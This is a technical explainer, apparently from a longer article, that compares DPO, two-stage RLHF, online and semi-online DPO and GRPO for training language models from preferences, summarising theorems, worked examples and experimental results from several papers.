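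DPO is instead trained to predict the judge's choices. The judge picks A and B equally often when comparing them, and prefers each to C 73% of the time. Shifting probability from B to A would improve the prediction for A against C, but worsen the predictions for B against C and for A against B. The loss is lowest when all three answers are equally likely, so DPO keeps the reference model's probabilities, however bad C is.

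Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is mis-specified, because it directly maximises the quantity used to score the result. In this example, the gap appears only if C's reward is more than 3β below that of the other answers. If the difference is smaller, the penalty makes the reference model the best available policy anyway. They also show that drawing new pairs from the policy during training doesn't always help DPO. In a version of the example with larger rewards, DPO still ends up at the reference model.

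When the reward model is too weak, it gives all three answers the same score because of the same conflict that affected DPO. Reinforcement learning then leaves the policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it finds the best policy. With unlimited labels, DPO does at least as well as RLHF in every case of this kind.

When the policy network and the reward model are both too weak but have the same limits, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward perform equally well. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for any number of labels. DPO fits an implicit reward. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same functions, training it on the same labels with the same loss gives the same reward, and reinforcement learning only turns that reward back into the policy DPO would have found. With a reference model,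 their theorem also requires that the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

If the reward model and the policy have different limits, either method can score higher. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can only give A a score of 0.1, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.1. It wrongly ranks C above B, and it predicts the judge's choices slightly worse than it would if it scored all three equally. The policy trained on it still scores 0.729, because it answers A 67% of the time and C only 24%. DPO, with the limited policy, stays at 0.667.

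Shi and colleagues conclude that better reward learning leads to a better policy. Their own example shows that a closer fit to the labels isn't enough, because the quality of the policy depends on whether errors in the reward push it towards bad answers.

The theorems also don't give the size of the differences. In another example, DPO beats RLHF even though the reward model can represent more functions than the policy's implicit reward can, but DPO's advantage is only about 0.000005.

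### A test on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a small model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing reward model for harmless answers as the true reward, so no person judged the results. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer.

Over three runs per setting, the results agreed with the theory. RLHF did better with a weak policy, and DPO did better with a weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

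The weak-policy test is the fairest, because both methods had access to the true reward for new answers. RLHF used it as its reward model, and the online version of DPO used it to calculate exact preference probabilities for each new pair. In the tests with a weak reward model, DPO still had the true reward, but RLHF used scores from a network trained on a separate preference dataset. DPO's advantage may therefore come from better labels as well as from avoiding a weak network.

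Both methods used the same 10,000 prompts and the same training schedule, with little tuning. The RLHF runs used a regression loss instead of PPO. This loss trains the policy to make the gap in implicit reward between two new answers match the gap in the reward model's scores. Replacing PPO made training more stable, but it also means the experiment doesn't compare DPO with the usual form of RLHF.

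The methods also differed when neither network was weakened. RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers increased the scale of the reward from 0.4 to 4. They attribute this to the fact that online DPO only approximates the RLHF objective during training, and the approximation gets worse as the differences in reward grow.

### Why DPO may need more labels

The methods can give different results when labels are limited, even if both networks can represent the right solution. A reward model has to learn only which answers earn a reward. A policy writes one token at a time, so DPO also has to learn how each token affects the rest of the answer.

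Suppose an answer has two tokens, and only the second earns a reward, which is 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise. After the opening "First", the reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time. After "Well", it does so only 10% of the time. A reward model can score both openings 0, but the best policy has to favour "First" because it is more likely to lead to a good second token.

How strongly it should do so depends on the soft value of each opening. This is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. With β = 1, the soft values are

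- after "First": ln(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.935
- after "Well": ln(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.159

The difference is 0.776, so the best policy multiplies the odds of "First" over "Well" by e^0.776 = 2.17. DPO has to learn this factor from the labels, although the factor depends as much on the reference model's behavior as on the reward.

Suppose that each token has d features and the judge's preferences depend on only k of them. The reward is then sparse, because most features have a weight of zero. The reference model's token probabilities may depend on all d features, and in that case the policy has to learn d nonzero weights instead of k.

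Shi and colleagues bound the average squared error in the reward gap over the training pairs, for linear models and two-token answers. With n labels and d features, only k of which matter, the error is at most d/n for DPO and (k log d)/n for a reward model that makes full use of the sparsity, ignoring constants. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the bounds are 0.1 for DPO and 0.007 for the reward model.

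But reaching 0.007 requires an estimator that may use at most 10 features and has to find the best ones. A brute-force search would have to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. A practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has a much weaker guarantee:

| Labels | Reward model, best 10 features | Reward model, practical estimator | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
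| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The figures in the table are upper limits on the error. Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO's error can't be lower than d/n, but only when the number of labels is at least on the order of d², which is a million here. With that many labels, the practical estimator's guarantee is worse than DPO's. Its guarantee is better only below about 14,500 labels, where the proof doesn't apply. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator, although that estimator may do better than its guarantee.

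The advantage also depends on training the reward model in a way that favors sparse solutions. The usual loss does not favor them, and the guarantee for a linear reward model trained with it is d/n, the same as for DPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the estimators to suit the task.

Real rewards may be less sparse than in this example. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, with 1,000 features and 10,000 labels, the best error would be about 0.03 to 0.05, a third to a half of DPO's.

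Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on GPT-2 Large, using 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. They trained one copy with DPO and another as a separate reward model, replacing its output layer so that it gave a single score. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same data and nearly the same settings. The separate reward model did better, especially with fewer pairs.

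This comparison held more factors equal than the four-case test did, but it measured how well the models learned the reward, not how well a policy answered prompts. It also didn't isolate sparsity as the cause. Researchers have proposed at least two other reasons why a reward model could learn from fewer labels.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training with new answers beat methods that used only a fixed set of pairs. They find this puzzling because a reward model learns about the judge's preferences only from the labels, so it can't add information about them. The answers that the policy generates during reinforcement learning can't either.

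Their explanation is the generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. To check a completed sudoku, we only have to look for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes, but filling in an empty grid takes much more work. A reward model could learn the rules from comparisons between valid and invalid grids, while DPO would have to learn how to fill in grids from the same comparisons.

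A large policy network can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, and some of those policies follow no sensible rule on new prompts. Two-stage RLHF first finds a simple reward that explains the labels, then looks for a policy that does well on it. This narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The narrower search can help even when the reward model and the policy are the same size, as long as training tends to find simple rewards first.

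Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation by using preference labels to train Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise posts. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had only one extra layer. They used DPO's loss for both the fixed pairs and the new answers, so a difference between PPO and DPO couldn't explain the results. The runs with new answers still needed extra computation to write and score them.

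They also looked for evidence against three other explanations:

- Two-stage training may do a better job of keeping the policy close to the reference model.
- Learning from the policy's own answers may make the optimisation easier.
- A reward model may be able to learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.

They found evidence that none of these fully accounts for the advantage, although they couldn't rule out that each contributes. Shi and colleagues cite two of the Pythia results in support of their own theory. The policy needed to be larger than the reward model to avoid mis-specification, and online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO when the policy was too limited.

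Their finite-data theorem is also a concrete case of the generation–verification gap. The sparse reward is easier to learn than the policy, which depends on all of the reference model's behavior.

However, a model can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a correct proof from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² and leaves that of an incorrect proof unchanged. The correct proof's implicit reward rises by 6.9β, so this reward now ranks the correct proof above the incorrect one, but the model will still almost never write the correct proof. Difficulty in writing good answers therefore can't by itself explain why an implicit reward ranks answers badly, though it could still explain why DPO produces a worse policy.

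### How implicit rewards generalise

The other explanation is that the two kinds of reward model calculate scores differently. A separate reward model processes the whole answer and multiplies the final hidden embedding by a list of weights. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, relative to the reference model. An update can therefore affect similar answers differently.

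Suppose we train each model on one pair, in which "Yes" beats "No", and then compare "Sure" with "Nope". The separate reward model might have these hidden embeddings:

| Answer | Hidden embedding | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | (−1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sure | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Nope | (−0.9, 0.1) | 0 | −0.45 |

Here training has changed the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). "Yes" now leads "No" by 1. "Sure" also leads "Nope" by 0.9, although neither was in the training pair, so the model has learned something about the meaning of the answers.

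If training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" changed only a language model's output weights for each token, it would raise the score of "Yes" and lower that of "No" but leave "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. The implicit rewards for "Sure" and "Nope" would still be equal. In practice, training changes the whole network, so some of the preference would carry over, but a change tied to particular tokens may not extend to answers with different wording.

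*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through learning dynamics, the way each update changes a model's scores. Shi and colleagues list it among several recent papers showing that DPO is not an ideal way to estimate a reward. They also cite experiments in which Razin and colleagues trained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, and DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did. These models are newer than GPT-2 Large, so Shi and colleagues' result on reward learning is less likely to be peculiar to one old model.

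The two explanations could both be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the generation–verification gap is the main cause, two-stage RLHF should have little advantage on tasks where a good answer is as easy to write as to recognise. If the cause is how implicit rewards generalise, DPO could do worse even on easy tasks, as in the comparison of "Sure" with "Nope". Its disadvantage should then be greatest when new answers use different words from the training pairs.

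### DPO against PPO, 2023–2024

Early head-to-head results fit the view that the quality of the reward model matters. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO could beat PPO. Shi and colleagues point out that PPO used a weak reward model, built from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs, or passes through the data.

Two studies from 2024 found the opposite. According to *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks if it used large batches, normalised its advantage estimates and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. The study also found that DPO could favour answers unlike any in its preference data, because its loss does not constrain the probabilities of those answers.

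That study shows that PPO can win with the right settings, so its results partly reflect tuning. In another of its comparisons, on Llama models, RLHF had a perfect reward signal and beat DPO. Such a signal scores every new answer correctly, which no reward model fitted to a limited set of labels can do. The comparison is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning on a true reward than about learning from preferences.

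*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Tülu 2, an earlier generation of the open models in the weak-answer experiments. Shi and colleagues cite it as showing that PPO can beat DPO when the reward model is good. This matches their theory, but in practice developers have to build the reward model from the same labels they could give to DPO.

### A comparison from July 2026

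Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared DPO with reinforcement learning on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, either directly or after SFT on these examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model.

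In each DPO pair, the preferred answer came from GPT-5.1 and the rejected one was a saved answer from Qwen. No person or model judged the pairs.

The "direct reward" runs used numerical ratings instead of preferences. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, rated the helpfulness and harmlessness of each new answer from 1 to 10, and the average rating was the reward. The policy trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that writes several answers to a prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. These runs show what a policy can learn from a capable model's ratings, but they are not two-stage RLHF in the sense used here, because they had no reward model fitted to comparisons.

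PARED, the paper's own method, learns a reward using a simple classifier trained to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's. The more an answer resembles GPT-5.1's, the higher its reward. The classifier uses eight numbers: Gemma's two ratings, the answer's length and five measures of its topic. The researchers refit it repeatedly as the policy changes.

They repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B as the policy. The table gives each policy's win rate against its original version, in per cent, excluding ties.

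| Training | Qwen, no SFT first | Qwen, after SFT | Gemma, no SFT first | Gemma, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

SFT alone reached 79.0% on Qwen and 50.1% on Gemma, so most of the difference between DPO's two Qwen results comes from SFT. On Qwen after SFT, DPO added only 3 points, which is within the margin of error, and training on the direct reward lowered the win rate by about 5 points. On Gemma after SFT, DPO added 4 points and the direct reward added almost 26. The direct reward did better than DPO in every column except Qwen after SFT.

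Without SFT, DPO hardly changed either model's standing. Of each model's 800 comparisons, 344 were ties for Qwen and 507 for Gemma. This was possibly because DPO trained for only 250 steps with β at 0.5, five times Rafailov and colleagues' usual setting. A higher β keeps a policy closer to its starting point. The paper reports no other DPO settings, so a better-tuned run might have done more. The rejected answers used to train Gemma also came from Qwen, so the pairs didn't include Gemma's own mistakes.

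The amount of training also differed. DPO went through 4,000 pairs of stored answers once, or 8,000 answers in total. The direct-reward runs lasted 1,250 steps of 64 answers each, so the policy wrote 80,000 new answers, and Gemma 3 27B rated each one for both qualities. The comparison kept the prompts and starting models the same across all three methods, but not the feedback, tuning or computation.

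The ratings may also have favoured the direct reward in the final evaluation. They measured helpfulness and harmlessness, which are close to what a judge of dialogue assesses, and both Gemma and the Gemini judge come from Google. Wiliński and colleagues chose models from different families for these roles to reduce this circularity, but note that doing so doesn't remove a judge's preferences for a certain style.

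PARED is a closer test of learned rewards, because DPO can learn from the same kind of pairs. It had a higher win rate than DPO in all four columns, although the 95% intervals overlap in three. Like the direct-reward runs, it had the benefit of 80,000 new answers and Gemma's ratings, so we can't attribute its lead to the learned reward alone.

Results can depend heavily on that reward. In a further test, the researchers fitted the classifier once and then left it unchanged, and the policy that started from SFT learned to write longer answers. Its average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% of SFT alone. When they removed length from the classifier's inputs and again left the classifier unchanged, the resulting policy had a win rate of 83.7%.

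## Fixed data and fresh samples

In the comparison by Wiliński and colleagues, DPO learned from 8,000 stored answers, while the policies trained on direct rewards generated 80,000 new ones. DPO can also train on answers that the policy has just generated, so researchers can keep the loss the same and change only the source of the answers.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which stored answers can differ from the policy's own. If another model wrote them, they may differ from the start. If the policy wrote them before training, they become less typical of its answers as training changes it. In both cases, the policy can begin to produce answers unlike any that were labelled.

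### Coverage

Coverage measures how well a dataset represents the answers that a policy gives. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. The coverage constant of a policy is then the largest value, over all answers y, of

π(y) / π_ref(y)

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 49.95% of the time each and answer C 0.1% of the time. A dataset of 1,000 pairs will contain about two examples of C. We can learn a lot from this data about a policy that answers A 90% of the time, because its coverage constant is about 1.8, but almost nothing about a policy that always answers C, because its constant is 1,000.

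Global coverage means one constant holds for every policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for two-stage RLHF. With either method, under its coverage condition, the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the coverage constant and ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers.

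Global coverage cannot be achieved for text, because there are so many possible answers that the reference model gives some of them almost no probability. The constant is enormous for a policy that always writes one of these answers.

The proof that DPO can fail relies on the weakness described earlier: its loss doesn't depend on answers nobody compared. If the implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01, the loss doesn't change, but at β = 0.1 each answer becomes 9.5% less likely and the lost probability goes to C. If the reference model never writes C, the KL penalty is infinite. A real network gives every answer some probability, so the penalty would be finite.

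In two-stage RLHF, the penalty on the policy's own answers limits this drift. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 1, C's probability could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.27%, however badly the reward model overrates it. At β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 22,000, and C's probability could reach 96%. Sampling from the policy therefore offers little protection against a bad reward model when the penalty is weak.

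Song and colleagues also tested whether new, unlabelled answers help. Their method, HyPO, uses DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers newly sampled from the policy. When they trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise posts, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 44.4% for DPO and 50.5% for HyPO. HyPO's policy also stayed closer to the reference model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's did in earlier published results.

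Likelihood displacement can also be useful if it moves probability to a better answer that the stored pairs don't contain. Suppose a network always scores B halfway between A and C, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. If the labels imply that B is worth 1 more than A, then at β = 1 the policy moves to 9% for A, 24% for B and 67% for C. That policy is right if C is worth 1 more than B. If C is a bad answer, a fresh comparison involving C would reveal the mistake.

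### One step of training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline, semi-online and online DPO at Meta. For a maths problem, one step of their training works as follows:

1. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. An answer checker marks each answer as correct or incorrect.
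3. A program picks a correct answer at random as the preferred one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, it skips the problem.
4. DPO's loss on the pair updates the policy.

For open-ended requests, a reward model scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair.

The three versions of DPO differ in how often the generator receives the policy's latest weights. In offline DPO it never does, so the starting model writes every answer and developers can prepare all the pairs in advance. In online DPO the generator receives the new weights after every update, and in semi-online DPO it receives them after every s updates. With s = 10, the last update before each refresh uses answers generated with weights that are nine updates old.

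Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses all eight answers and their numerical scores. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get an advantage. If three answers are correct, the average is 0.375, so the advantage is +0.625 for each correct answer and −0.375 for each incorrect answer. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes. In this example, the advantages would become +1.29 and −0.77. Lanchantin and colleagues left out the division.

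### The gap between offline and online training

Earlier work had found that online training does better than offline training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss on both stored and new answers. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, labelling the stored pairs and scoring the final policies. A smaller preference model, trained on those same pairs, labelled the new answers, so the online runs used no extra information about the judge.

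Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

The online runs had used more varied answers, so Tang and colleagues tested whether this explained the runs' advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. This closed little of the gap, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply with more shuffling.

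It therefore matters when the policy is trained on an answer, as well as whether the dataset contains it. A comparison probably helps most while the policy is still likely to generate the answers being compared. Song and colleagues' theory doesn't explain this result, because they leave DPO with newly labelled answers to future work.

Training on high-quality stored answers did not match training on fresh ones. When the finished online policy wrote both answers in every stored pair, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. It did better when at least one answer came from the starting model. Using larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly. Shi and colleagues prove that even fresh pairs can't produce a good policy if the network is unable to represent one.

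Guo and colleagues used online DPO to train a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on new pairs of its own answers, which a larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 8%, and the rest were ties. However, the offline run used human labels, so the two runs differed in both the answers and the labeller.

The choice of labeller made a large difference. Offline DPO used human labels on old answers. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat it in 82% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L labelled the new answers. With the two smaller PaLM 2 models as labellers, online DPO did worse than offline DPO, winning only 47% and 36% of comparisons.

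### Meta's comparison of DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues gave offline, semi-online and online DPO the same source of labels, and compared them with GRPO. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The maths problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. The researchers removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000. An open-source checker called Math-Verify marked the answers. For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers.

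The maths columns show the percentage of correct answers. The AlpacaEval 2 column shows the length-corrected win rate on open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. ArenaHard also tests open-ended requests, but uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
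| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6 points, while the methods that used fresher answers all gained 10 to 12, with differences among them within the margin of error. Refreshing the generator only once every 100 updates was enough to get the larger gain, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless.

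For open-ended requests, the gap between offline and online DPO was 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on ArenaHard. Online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it by 4 on ArenaHard, so neither of these two methods is clearly better.

The starting model wrote all the answers for offline DPO, so they were familiar to the policy at first. The gap more likely comes from the policy's later changes. In the maths runs, however, the reference model also differed. Semi-online and online DPO periodically replaced it with a newer copy of the policy, while offline DPO kept the original, so the penalty did less to hold semi-online and online DPO near the starting model. On open-ended requests, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, and the gap was still large.

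The DPO runs were often unstable. On maths, online DPO's answers became extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell. Lanchantin and colleagues think this happened because the model's short answers were more often correct at the start. On open-ended requests, the reward model gave longer answers higher scores and answers grew longer, so they picked the best checkpoint using a reward adjusted for length.

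The source of the preference labels also affects which skills improve. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt, each with its own source of labels, raised the Math500 score to 57.3 and the ArenaHard score to 57.1.

In these experiments, DPO's update used only the order of two answers, and it did about as well as GRPO's update, which used the scores. But the order itself came from scores given by a checker or reward model, much as Khorasani and colleagues made their preferences from Q-values. The results support using pairs in the loss, but we can't infer from them how well DPO would have done with fresh comparisons from people.

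### What a right-or-wrong pair discards

When every answer is either right or wrong, an ordering loses very little information. Suppose one policy solves a problem 60% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. If a checker compares one answer from each, the first policy wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons and loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Its 10-point lead equals the difference in success rates. This holds for any two policies, so the more accurate one always wins more often than it loses. In the earlier choice between policies A and B, where returns could be 0, 1 or 10, the better policy did not win more often than it lost.

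The updates are closely related too. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and no limit on the size of an update, GRPO changes the parameters in the direction

w × (average of ∇ log π over correct answers − average of ∇ log π over incorrect answers)

DPO's update has the same form, but with one preferred answer, one rejected answer and a different weight. In standard GRPO, the weight w is √(mn)/(m + n) for a problem with m correct and n incorrect answers. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, w is mn/(m + n)², so a problem with four correct answers out of eight gets 2.3 times the weight of a problem with one. DPO gives the two problems equal weight while the policy is close to its reference model.

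Training on a single pair therefore discards the share of correct answers, which measures how hard the problem is for the policy, and leaves six of the eight answers unused. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaging the losses, but this made no substantial difference.

Sampling several answers to each problem still helps, because it makes a usable pair more likely. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, two answers include both a correct and an incorrect one 18% of the time, and eight answers do so 57% of the time. For GRPO, Lanchantin and colleagues measured accuracy on Math500 of 55.7% with groups of four answers, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports higher accuracy with groups of eight than with groups of two.

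Partial credit would bring back the problem with policies A and B. Suppose a program's score is the share of tests it passes. One policy always writes programs that pass 40% of the tests, while 45% of a second policy's programs pass every test and the rest pass none. The first policy wins 55% of comparisons, although its average score is lower. An update based on average scores would favour the second.

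That argument assumes that the size of a score is meaningful. This is true of the share of tests a program passes, but a reward model may rank answers well and still exaggerate the differences between them. GOPO, a variant of GRPO, uses only each answer's rank in its group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GOPO learned faster than GRPO when a reward model supplied the scores, and that the gap widened as the reward model became noisier. The guide still recommends GRPO when a checker can give exact scores.

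By contrast, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that numerical ratings from AI models agreed with people more often than the models' pairwise choices did. A policy trained on the ratings also outperformed one trained with Guo and colleagues' online method. The two methods use different losses, so the ratings may not account for the whole improvement.

### Larger and more recent models

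Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with a larger or reasoning-trained model. It is therefore uncertain whether semi-online DPO would perform as well as GRPO on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The closest recent comparison gives mixed support for online training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The offline methods used pairs built from the models' own answers, and the online method was a version of GRPO with groups of four. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

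| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 |
| Offline DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 |

GRPO was 9 points ahead of DPO on the 1.5B model but slightly behind on the 0.5B one. On MATH, a harder test that the training didn't target, the five methods tested on the 1.5B model were within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training, and thinks some of the differences on GSM8K come from how well the models format their answers.

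This comparison can't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of GRPO's loss, because the main experiment didn't include online DPO. Li also didn't run GRPO on the 3B and 7B models. On the 7B model, offline DPO reached 83.9%, compared with 76.4% for SFT, so the ranking of methods on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach without making the same comparison with GRPO. *SVSR* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to train a model that reasons about images and text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses a checker to sort the current policy's answers into correct and incorrect, and trains on the contrast between them.

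### The cost of labels and answers

A developer can label stored pairs once and reuse them in any number of training runs. Online training needs new labels in every run, and each update has to wait for them. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, which took around 256,000 samples. At one minute per sample, a person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to label them all.

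Online experiments therefore usually rely on automatic labels. A checker takes very little compute, but someone must already know the right answers. A reward model scores each answer in a single pass but needs training first. A language model can judge without that training, but Guo and colleagues had theirs compare each pair twice, once in each order, to offset its bias towards an answer's position.

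Writing the answers also takes time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 more for running the generator. In online DPO, the generator can't start on the next answers until the latest update is finished. With s = 10, it can write the answers for ten updates in parallel while the policy trains. The researchers expect this to save time, especially with large models, but report no measured speed-up.

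Training can become unstable if the generator goes too long without new weights. On maths, giving it new weights every 100 updates (s = 100) worked as well as doing so after every update (s = 1), but on open-ended requests, training with s = 100 was too unstable to use. The open-ended runs had only 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so the generator would have gone through all of them about three times before receiving new weights.

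DPO also needs less memory per update than GRPO because it trains on two answers per prompt instead of the whole group. The difference grows with the length of the answers. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that long written reasoning made GRPO too resource-intensive for larger models. It recommends repeated rounds of a DPO variant as more practical, although its GRPO comparison used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.
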